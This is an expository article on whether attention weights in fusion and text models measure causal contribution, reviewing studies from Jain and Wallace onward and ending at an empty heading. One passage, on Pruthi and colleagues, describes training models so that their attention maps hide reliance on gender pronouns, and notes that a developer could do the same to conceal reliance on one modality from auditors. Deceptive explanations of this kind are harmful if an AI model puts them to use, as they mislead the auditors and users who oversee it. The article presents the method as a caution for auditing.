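# Attention weights and causal contribution in fusion models

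## Attention weights and the models that fuse several inputs

A fusion model is a machine-learning model that combines two or more inputs, such as an image and a text or a heart-rate trace and a speech recording, into one output. Each kind of input is called a modality. Many fusion models combine inputs using attention, which gives every piece of input a positive weight and takes the weighted sum of the pieces. Because the weights sum to one, they look like shares of credit, and researchers often interpret them as showing which input produced the output.

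An input can receive most of a model's attention without affecting the output. Suppose a model that answers questions about photographs is given a picture of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?". It outputs "red", with 80% of its attention weight on the image and 20% on the question. Suppose also that nearly all buses in the training photographs were red, and that the model would have output "red" for a blue bus or a blank picture too. Then the image had no effect on the answer. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for multimodal models, describes how VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, pairs each question with two contrasting images to reduce language bias (answers that follow from the wording alone).

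A source is anything that attention can draw on, from a single word to a whole image. A source's causal contribution is the change in a specified output when someone changes that source in a specified way. Swapping the red bus for a blue one and rerunning the model measures a causal contribution, which the plot of weights does not measure directly. How well the weights can substitute for this measurement depends first on what they are.

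### How attention produces one output

A transformer, the network design behind most current fusion models, works on tokens: word pieces, square patches of an image, short frames of sound. Each token enters as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every source $j$, divides by the square root of the key's length $d$ so that long vectors do not inflate the scores, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

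$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $c_i$ is the attention output at position $i$. Queries and keys determine the weight, which multiplies the content held in the value vector $v_j$. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics, gives the usual explanation that the weights determine "how much each position contributes to the output at position i". Here, "output" means the intermediate vector $c_i$, not the word "red".

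A good deal happens between the two. Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. A further matrix $W_h$ maps each head's output back to the common format, and the layer adds the sum to the vector that came in:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h W_h \, c_i^{(h)} .$$

The added $x_i$ is the residual connection, which carries the old content of position $i$ forward without an attention weight. Kibria and colleagues point out that these connections carry a significant share of the information flow and that explanation research has not examined them thoroughly. The updated vectors then pass through another small network, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the result. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore produces 1,024 tables of weights for one bus.

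### Designs for fusing the inputs

What a weight can compare depends on which sources share a softmax, and fusion designs differ on exactly this point.

In cross-attention, the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from another. In the bus model, for example, the text positions might supply the queries, and the image patches the keys and values. Among the 55 publications that Kibria and colleagues reviewed, 13 use cross-attention in one direction, typically for captioning, translation or answering questions about images, and 6 use it in both directions, as in LXMERT, an image-and-text encoder. The formula above still applies, but the weights now cover only the image patches, so they add up to 100% on the image for every photograph and question. They can be used to rank one patch above another but not to rank the image against the text, because the text enters through the queries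 and the residual connection.

Early concatenation puts the tokens of all modalities into one sequence and applies ordinary self-attention to it. The review lists 13 publications with this design. In this design, image and text tokens compete in the same softmax, so a figure like "80% on the image" is meaningful.

Other models compress each modality into a single vector before fusion. *EEG-Based Multimodal Learning via Hyperbolic Mixture-of-Curvature Experts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that recognises emotions from video, audio and electroencephalography (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Its attention has three sources, and each modality draws only on the other two.

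The softmax can also run over named variables. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. This forecasting model uses variables such as past sales, oil prices and holidays. At every time step, a small network takes all the variables as input and outputs one softmax weight $w_j$ per variable. A separate small network for each variable turns it into a processed vector $\tilde{\xi}_j$, and the model computes the sum $\sum_j w_j \tilde{\xi}_j$. This sum has the same form as an attention output, although the weights don't come from comparing queries with keys. Since each weight depends on all the variables, a variable can affect the sum both through its own term and by changing the weights of the others.

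The same model has an attention layer over time steps, which Lim and colleagues modified because they did not trust the standard version as an explanation. They argue that when every head has its own value matrix, the weights alone do not indicate a feature's importance, because a weight of 0.5 in one head multiplies different content from a weight of 0.5 in another. They gave all heads one shared value matrix and averaged the heads' weights, so the averaged weight is the coefficient on the shared value. Averaging over heads is also common in standard transformers, but there the averaged weight is not a coefficient on any value.

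### Attention mass and the number of tokens

To get from thousands of weights to one figure per modality, a researcher has to add and average. Let $G$ be the group of sources that belong to one modality, and choose a set of layers $L$, a set of heads $H$ in each, and a set of query positions $Q$. The attention mass of $G$ is

$$M_G = \frac{1}{|L|\,|H|\,|Q|} \sum_{l \in L} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)} .$$

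The masses of all modalities in the same softmax sum to one. $L$, $H$ and $Q$ are free choices, and they can reverse the result. Suppose a model has two layers with two heads each, and the answer position places weights of 0.95 and 0.85 on the image in layer 1, and of 0.60 and 0.10 in layer 2. The mean over all four heads is 0.63, so the image leads. The mean over the last layer alone is 0.35, so the text leads. The most image-heavy head of the last layer alone gives 0.60.

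The choice of queries can change the image's measured share of attention just as much. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If 576 image tokens come first, they place all their weight on the image. If 50 text tokens follow and each splits its weight evenly between image and text, the image's share is 96% averaged over all 626 positions but 50% at the answer position.

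Even with these choices fixed, an image's attention mass depends on the number of tokens. An image cut into a grid of 24 by 24 patches yields 576 tokens. With 50 tokens of text, a head that ignores content and scores all tokens equally gives each a weight of 1/626, so the image's mass is 576/626, or 92%. With four times as many patches the image would get 98%, and with a quarter as many, 74%. With 576 patches, the 80% in the bus example is therefore less than the image would get under uniform attention, and the average text token receives about 2.9 times the weight of the average image token. For the two modalities to have equal mass, that ratio would have to be 11.5. If scores were constant within each modality, the text scores would then have to be 2.4 higher than the image scores before the softmax.

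Dividing a modality's attention mass by its share of the tokens removes this distortion. In the bus example, the ratio is 0.87 for the image and 2.5 for the text, which reverses the first impression. However, the ratio is still calculated only from attention weights, and nobody has yet altered the photograph to see how the output changes.

Designs with few sources have the same issue on a smaller scale. Lim and colleagues applied their forecasting model to grocery sales and reported each variable's median selection weight as variable importance, highlighting values above 0.1. The model has separate softmaxes for 9 static variables, 11 past inputs and 8 known future inputs, so uniform weights would be 0.111, 0.091 and 0.125. The 0.1 threshold is below the uniform weight in two of the three groups. Among the future inputs, the day of the month exceeds the threshold at 0.116, although its uniform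 weight would be 0.125. National holidays have a median weight of 0.138 among the past inputs and 0.220 among the future inputs, which is 59% higher. Relative to the uniform weight in each group, the future weight is about 16% higher.

### How researchers read the weights

Kibria and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for peer-reviewed work from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models with several modalities or input streams, or with generated output. Attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation they found. Studies differed in which layers and heads they used. One group averaged the heads of the last cross-attention layer, another averaged over all decoder layers, and a third printed all eight heads separately. Several studies did not specify a rule. One plotted last-layer weights for a model that predicts depression from health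 records but did not explain how the heads were combined. Another reported "top attention scores" for a model that codes hospital discharge summaries but gave no method for calculating them. Readers cannot interpret such plots and scores with any confidence, because the choice of layers and heads can change the result considerably.

More recent papers use the word "contribution" for the weights themselves. Zhou and colleagues define a modality's contribution as the attention it receives from the other modalities, normalised to 100%. They obtained 36.0% for EEG, 33.6% for video and 30.5% for audio on recordings of 42 people expressing five emotional states, using a variant of their model without the final fusion scheme. They take the ranking as support for their design, which favours modalities with a richer hierarchical structure. Uniform attention would give each modality 33.3%, so EEG is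 2.7 points above the uniform value.

In the same paper, the model trained on one modality at a time reached a balanced accuracy of 62.7% with EEG, 60.5% with audio and 53.8% with video. Zhou and colleagues note that EEG ranks first in both attention and accuracy, but not that audio and video change places. Audio received the least attention but was more accurate than video on its own. This does not prove the attention ranking wrong, because a modality that does well alone may add little once EEG is present if the two carry the same information. Accuracy also varied by 8 to 11 points (one standard deviation) in each single-modality test. Someone dropping a sensor to save money would choose audio based on attention and video based on single-modality accuracy, but neither ranking measures how the fused model would perform without that sensor.

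Singh, Kapse and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context-aware Modality Fusion Transformer (SCOUT)*, interpret a fusion gate in a similar way. Their model writes pathology reports from microscope slides and has three streams: small patches of tissue, the whole slide, and a list of diagnostic concepts. For each generated token, the model runs cross-attention over each stream separately, and a gate combines the three results using softmax weights, with one set for every head and feature. Averaged over tokens, heads and features in the last decoder layer, the weights were about 0.5 to 0.6 for the patches, 0.25 to 0.31 for the concepts and 0.14 to 0.22 for the slide. Singh and colleagues call these values "learned modality contributions", but warn that the gates describe how the model allocates weight internally and are not causal measures of importance.

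The architecture supports this warning. The slide and concept streams are patch features rescaled and shifted according to slide or concept information, so all three streams carry patch content and the gate cannot separate it. Each cross-attention block also has a residual connection, so the weight the gate assigns to "patches" also applies to some of the decoder's state, which is built from the text so far. Singh and colleagues compared versions of the model with different inputs. Adding the slide and concept inputs by plain concatenation raised BLEU-4, a measure of word-sequence overlap with the reference report, from 0.728 to 0.755. Because that comparison adds both inputs together, it cannot confirm that concepts matter more than the slide.

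Work of this kind tends to blur two standards for judging an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model relied on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A heatmap with a bright patch on the bus is highly plausible, since a person would look at the bus, but it is unfaithful if the model produced "red" from the question alone. Conversely, a heatmap centred on a photographer's watermark looks absurd but may be an accurate record of a model that learned to use watermarks.

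The studies reviewed by Kibria and colleagues evaluated explanations by human judgement much more often than by checking them against the model's behaviour. The review's table of evaluation methods has 18 entries for faithfulness and 47 for qualitative assessment by people, which covers whether an explanation seemed intuitive, agreed with domain knowledge or compared well with another one. Some studies appear several times, so these are not counts of papers. The table also understates how often researchers ran interventions, because the review excluded studies that validated a model through ablation (removing a part and observing the effect) without applying an established explanation method.

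Expert approval of an attention map cannot show whether the model used the bus, because the expert sees the same bright patch either way. Testing whether attention is faithful requires comparing each source's weight with its causal contribution. Researchers can measure that contribution by removing the source and rerunning the model, or by averaging the source's effect over all the orders in which the sources could be added, which gives its Shapley value. These measures can disagree with each other as well as with the weights, so anyone claiming that attention is faithful has to specify which output and which change they mean, such as the probability of "red" when a blue bus replaces the red one.

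## The arguments over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers in natural language processing began openly disputing whether attention weights match causal contributions. Most of the experiments used small recurrent networks that classify text, and only a few involved two inputs. Transformers have since replaced those networks in most uses, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The arguments apply beyond these networks, but some of the findings depended on the recurrent architecture.

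Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the case against treating weights as credit. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Consistency: if attention weights explain an output faithfully, they rank the inputs much as other measures of importance do, such as gradients and the effect of leaving an input out.
2. Exclusivity: if attention weights explain an output faithfully, very different weights on the same input would give a different output.
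3. In trained models, the weights often agree poorly with the other measures, and very different weights often give the same output.
4. Therefore, attention weights do not in general explain outputs faithfully.

Given the findings in step 3, either consistency or exclusivity is enough on its own to establish the conclusion, so a defender of attention has to answer both.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

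Jain and Wallace mainly tested a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer weights the hidden states, and a final layer turns their weighted sum into a prediction. Seven of the tasks were to sort film reviews, tweets, news or hospital discharge summaries into two classes.

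The remaining tasks had two inputs. In the question-answering tasks, which used CNN news articles and the short artificial stories of the bAbI dataset, the question supplied the query, and attention ran over the article or story. The SNLI dataset pairs each premise with a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis supplied the query, and attention ran over the premise. These tasks have the same layout as cross-attention between a question and an image.

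Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The first was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, which they calculated with the attention weights held fixed. For the second, leave-one-out, they deleted the word, reran the model and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For each text, they ranked the words by weight and by each measure of importance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree and 30% disagree.

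| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

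The table gives the mean τ between attention weights and each measure, with a range where the classes differ. The averaging encoder in the last column processes each word separately before attention, and its weights agree with the gradients far better than the recurrent encoder's do. (Its 0.84 on bAbI is less reliable because this encoder was much worse at answering questions.) Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent hidden states cause the weaker agreement. Each state can carry information from the whole text, but a heatmap assigns its weight to a single word.

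They also considered whether irrelevant words, whose ranking is arbitrary, had lowered τ. Such noise should equally reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, however, τ was more than 0.2 higher between those two measures than between attention and leave-one-out. SNLI was the only exception.

The objection to the consistency premise is that it treats the other measures as a standard, although they may not agree with each other. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested five newer attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the output. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the text. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two to approximate Shapley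 values. The researchers applied all five methods to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets.

Leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, the attribution methods agreed with one another at an average τ of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and only 0.11 on DistilBERT. On one set of film-review sentences, the agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 to 0.05 with the change of model. Attention agreed with the attribution methods at 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On the transformer, then, attention was slightly closer to the attribution methods than they were to each other. (The figure for DistilBERT comes from attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers to trace them back to the input words.)

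Someone who rejects attention on the transformer for lack of agreement would also have to reject at least four of the five attribution methods. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is a poor test, since several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, for example, there may be no fact about which of them matters more. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a longer version of the work, Neely, Schouten and colleagues advise people to check whether explanations fit human intuition for the use at hand. This seems less suited to testing faithfulness than the diagnostic tests they had recommended a year earlier, because intuition can only judge plausibility.

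Neely and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues that found the disagreement for tables and images as well as text. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to study where the methods fail. It identifies the choice of baseline, the "blank" input that some methods compare against, as one cause of misinterpretation.

Part of the original finding holds despite this objection. Leave-one-out measures what happens when a particular word is removed, so a τ of 0.30 on film reviews means that attention weights predicted the effects of deletion poorly in that model, whatever Integrated Gradients or LIME would have given. Whether deletion is the right thing to measure is still an open question. If a photograph and its caption both show that a bus is red, removing either one alone may change nothing, and leave-one-out would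 then give both a score of zero. Shapley values treat such overlap differently.

### Different weights with the same output

To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times for each text. In many texts the typical change in the output was small, even when one word had originally had a large weight. They then searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and can't exceed 0.69. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum distance. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

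For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, however, changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words in the discharge summary that are near-certain signs of diabetes, so that the prediction drops when those words lose attention weight.

The structure of the model goes a long way towards explaining why alternatives are so easy to find. For a two-way classification, the final layer reduces each hidden state $h_i$ to a score $s_i = \theta \cdot h_i$, and the output is

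$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Any weights that give the same weighted sum give the same output. With three words scoring 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the middle word yields 1, and so does splitting it equally between the outer two. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so 179 non-negative weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to one and reproduce the weighted score.

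In the extreme case, the recurrent network has spread the same evidence over every hidden state, so all the scores are equal and the choice of attention weights makes no difference. Deleting the word that supplied the evidence could still reverse the prediction. Shuffling weights over fixed hidden states cannot detect this, because the word has already influenced those states.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the findings on consistency but not the use of exclusivity. They objected that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that weights may offer one explanation without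 offering the only one. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer and that an output can have more than one plausible explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that keep more of the model intact. They first froze the attention weights at uniform values and retrained the model, reasoning that attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. They then trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. Next, they used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, and compared its accuracy with these weights to its accuracy with others. Finally, they trained a full second model, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as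 different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, on the four datasets they kept.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
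| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Uniform weights lowered the score by 0.07 on the diabetes task but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets and SST, a set of film-review sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets as unsuitable for the debate and kept SST as a borderline case. Across random restarts, the weights hardly varied on SST but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, even with no adversary. This makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for that group less striking.

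The word-by-word model did better on all four tasks with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter. That is a fair inference about the task, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful, because weights can be useful to a second model without reflecting what the first model relied on.

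The adversary partly succeeded. On IMDb it reached an F1 of 0.906 with predictions very close to the original's, although its weights were an average distance of 0.405 from the original's. Pushing the distance to the maximum lowered F1 on the diabetes task to 0.643, whereas a distance of 0.65 on SST lowered it by only about 0.02. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that weights are manipulable, but much less so than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. The adversary's weights were also poor guides for the word-by-word model on every task except anemia. The comparison is a little unfair on diabetes, because the adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690 there.

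An adversary proves that the same predictions can come with very different heatmaps, which matters to anyone who has only the predictions and the heatmap. It does not prove that the original model's attention weights are unfaithful, because the adversary is a different model with its own weights.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, turned that possibility into a method. They chose a group of words that the model needs, such as gender pronouns, and added a penalty to the training loss:

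$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_j\Big).$$

The sum is the attention mass on the group $G$, and the penalty grows as this mass approaches one. One task was to identify the gender in Wikipedia biographies, which the researchers had labelled by pronouns alone. BERT, a larger transformer, classified every biography correctly when the pronouns were available, and its attention mass on them averaged 80.8% over heads. Its accuracy was 72.8% when the pronouns were removed. After training with the penalty, the mass was below 0.001% but accuracy was 99.9%, so the model must still have used the pronouns.

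The researchers identified two ways in which smaller models kept their accuracy. In a BiLSTM, recurrent connections carried information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before attention, so over 99% of predictions were still correct when the pronouns' weights were set to exactly zero after training. A model without recurrence instead learned larger vectors for the pronouns, which compensated for their small weights (the next section covers the size of value vectors). Its accuracy fell to about 50% when those weights were set to zero. The manipulation did reduce accuracy on a sentiment task, where the BiLSTM dropped from 76.9% to 61.0%.

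We can infer little from these results about models trained without such a penalty. But an auditor cannot use attention weights as evidence without knowing how the developer trained the model. Because the penalty acts on attention mass, a developer could in principle apply it to all the tokens of one modality, for instance to make a medical model appear to ignore a patient's photograph.

### Erasing what attention selects

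One can test the weights without either premise by removing the sources that received the weight and rerunning the rest of the model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with networks that sort questions by topic or predict review ratings. They set selected weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recorded the change in the output. They removed hidden states rather than words, so their test required only that attention rank its immediate inputs correctly, a weaker requirement than Jain and Wallace's.

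The item with the highest weight usually had more effect than one chosen at random, and in most exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. However, even when two weights differed by 0.4, the items often had almost the same effect. In the great majority of texts, removing the highest-weighted item did not change the predicted class. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant, as when several sentences of a question show that it is about sports.

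They therefore removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention was usually better than a random order but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

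The results depended heavily on how far the encoder spread information between words. When each word's vector drew on only two neighbours on each side, the predicted class changed much sooner than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's results with an averaging encoder agree, so two experiments with different measures found attention most informative when no encoder had mixed information between words.

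Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, question whether experiments like these can support causal claims. They apply the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention that changes a single variable and holds the other causes of the outcome fixed. They argue that nobody can change an attention weight in isolation, because it depends on everything in the earlier layers. They conclude that attention weights cannot be causal explanations by definition, and recommend non-causal explanations for neural networks.

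That conclusion seems too strong for these models. Jain and Wallace's program held the hidden states fixed and overwrote only the weights, which isolates the last step, from weights to output. But the objection identifies two real difficulties. Because the weights sum to one, raising one lowers others, and the experimenter has to decide which. An effect on the last step also can't be attributed to a word alone, because the word's hidden state contains information about its neighbours. The first difficulty is worse in a transformer, where changing a weight in one layer alters the queries and keys of later layers, so the experimenter must also choose whether to let the later weights adjust. Replacing a photograph of a red bus with one of a blue bus avoids both problems, because nothing inside the model determines the photograph.

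### Attribution to the input, and explanations for people

If the aim is to learn which inputs mattered, attention may be a strange place to start. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that most papers in the debate wanted to give a model developer a faithful ranking of the input words. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, exist for exactly this purpose. Such methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight covers one point along it. Occlusion, for example, gives input $i$ the score

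$$f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0),$$

where $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$. This takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ words. Gradient methods are cheaper, and the simplest ones need one forward and one backward pass, so convenience is hardly a reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that people judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients.

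The low agreement among attribution methods weakens this advice without refuting it. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, so a developer who follows them still has to choose between rankings that may hardly correlate. They also point out that blanking out a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so that the output changes because the input is odd rather than because something important is missing. Their question is still worth asking about fusion models, since an image's attention mass is at best a substitute for an attribution to the image.

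They accept that attention may be useful where the goal or the user is different, and cite a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation. On that definition, a second explanation does not undermine the first, and only tests with people can show whether attention succeeds as an explanation. They agree that alternative weights are a reason for caution if an explanation must be faithful.

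An explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions of whether someone was a surgeon or a physician, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. All the models used gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary weights, and none when they saw weights trained to avoid gender words. They still rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary highlighting. The study shows that such deception is possible, but three participants are too few to estimate how often it would work.

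Akula and Zhu (2022) ran a larger experiment in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They split 180 people into a control group, which received no explanation of a bird classifier, and eight groups that each received a different kind. People who saw what the paper calls attention-based explanations were no better than the control group at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong. Explanations based on concepts or on counterfactual images did help.

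However, the classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network without attention layers, and the "attention" maps were heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and three similar techniques. Neely and colleagues instead treated LIME as an alternative to attention and compared the two. The experiment is evidence that heatmaps as a format may not help people predict a model's errors, but it has no bearing on whether softmax weights are faithful.

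### From recurrent text classifiers to fusion transformers

The finding least likely to transfer from a BiLSTM with one attention layer to a fusion transformer is that the weights hardly matter. Bastings and Filippova note that replacing learned weights with uniform ones degrades machine translation substantially, while even random weights have little effect on text classification. In Pruthi and colleagues' translation model, uniform weights lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 18.5. Neely and colleagues found that uniform weights reduced DistilBERT's accuracy on one set of sentence pairs from 77.9% to 59.9%, but a BiLSTM's only from 66.7% to 65.9%. In a fusion model, cross-attention may be the main way image information reaches the text, so scrambling its weights should hurt performance considerably.

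A model can depend on attention without its weights ranking the sources correctly. DistilBERT depended heavily on attention, yet its weights agreed poorly with every attribution method tested. The weights in such models can also be manipulated. Pruthi and colleagues moved attention away from the words that mattered in BERT. In translation, they cut the attention mass on the aligned source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

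The mixing of information before attention is probably a bigger problem in a transformer than in a BiLSTM. A BiLSTM mixes words once, in its recurrent layer, before applying attention, while a transformer mixes tokens in every layer, so by the later layers the vector at an image position may contain much of the question. A transformer also has no single set of attention weights to test, and a failure of rollout on DistilBERT does not show that every other way of combining them would fail. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention, and lower layers in large models, might behave differently from what they had tested.

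The two-input tasks come closest to fusion, but for SNLI and the CNN questions Jain and Wallace ranked only the words of the text that attention ran over. Their modest correlations are therefore a reason for caution when ranking image patches by cross-attention weight, but they don't bear on whether the image or the question contributed more. Exclusivity also held up better on the CNN questions, where a model must choose among many possible answers and so has fewer ways to arrive at the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights there made it considerably harder to preserve the answer than in two-way classification.

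Claims about whole modalities also need a different statistic. Kendall's τ is informative for a review of 179 words, but an image and a question form a single pair, so for any one example τ can only be +1 or −1. With three modalities, as in Zhou and colleagues' emotion model, it has four possible values. To test whether attention mass measures a modality's contribution, a researcher has to check, over many examples, whether removing the image changes the output more when the image's mass is higher. Comparing models with different designs would also help, because the mass could correlate with contribution within one model and still be far too high or too low in every example.

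## Why a large weight can make a small contribution

A source's contribution to the output depends on both its attention weight and the content that the weight multiplies. One of the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained with a penalty for attending to pronouns gave them tiny weights but kept using them by making their vectors larger. Models trained without such a penalty show a milder mismatch between weight and contribution, and vector length is only one of its causes.

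### From the weight to the answer score

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the attention output as a sum with one term per source. Each head's output matrix $W_h$ is linear, so applying it to every value vector before the sum gives the same result as applying it afterwards. With the projected value vector $u_j^{(h)} = W_h v_j^{(h)}$, the update of position $i$ becomes

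$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} u_j^{(h)} .$$

Source $j$ adds the inner sum over heads, and the split is exact. How much of it reaches the answer depends on the rest of the network. In the simplest case, the model computes the score of an answer such as "red" as the dot product of $x_i'$ with a fixed vector $w$:

$$s = w \cdot x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, (w \cdot u_j^{(h)}) .$$

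The term $w \cdot u_j^{(h)}$ is the amount that source $j$ adds to the score per unit of weight.

Suppose a model of this kind has one head and two sources. Source A has a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.5 per unit of weight. Source B has a weight of 0.2 and adds 4 per unit. A bypass, meaning a path to the output that avoids these weights, adds 1. Here the bypass is the residual term $w \cdot x_i$. The score is

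$$s = 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.2 .$$

A has four times the weight of B, but A contributes 0.4 and B contributes 0.8. A therefore supplies a third of what passes through attention and 18% of the whole score, well below the 80% it would get if the weights were read as shares of credit.

### The length of the value vector

The simplest reason a large weight can make a small contribution is that some value vectors are shorter than others. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the projected vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

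For most tokens, length was almost uncorrelated with weight (rank correlation −0.06), so it blurred the ranking by weight without systematically reversing it. But the separator that marks the end of each passage received very large weights, and its weight and length had a correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. A position that receives a large weight but passes on little that affects the output is called an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head still has to distribute its full weight when no position holds useful information. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found that changing the weights on separators did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words.

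An attention sink among one modality's tokens increases that modality's total attention weight. A model's preference for some tokens over others can also appear in the lengths of their vectors but barely show in the weights. In BERT, common words had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

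Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose norm-based analysis, which replaces the weight with the length of what the source adds:

$$n_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} u_j^{(h)} \Big\rVert .$$

One test compared attention weights with norms on German-to-English translation. It checked whether the source word with the highest value for each translated word was the one human annotators had aligned with it. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure. Human alignments record which words correspond in meaning, but a model could use other words to choose its translation, so the test is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

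### The direction relative to the answer

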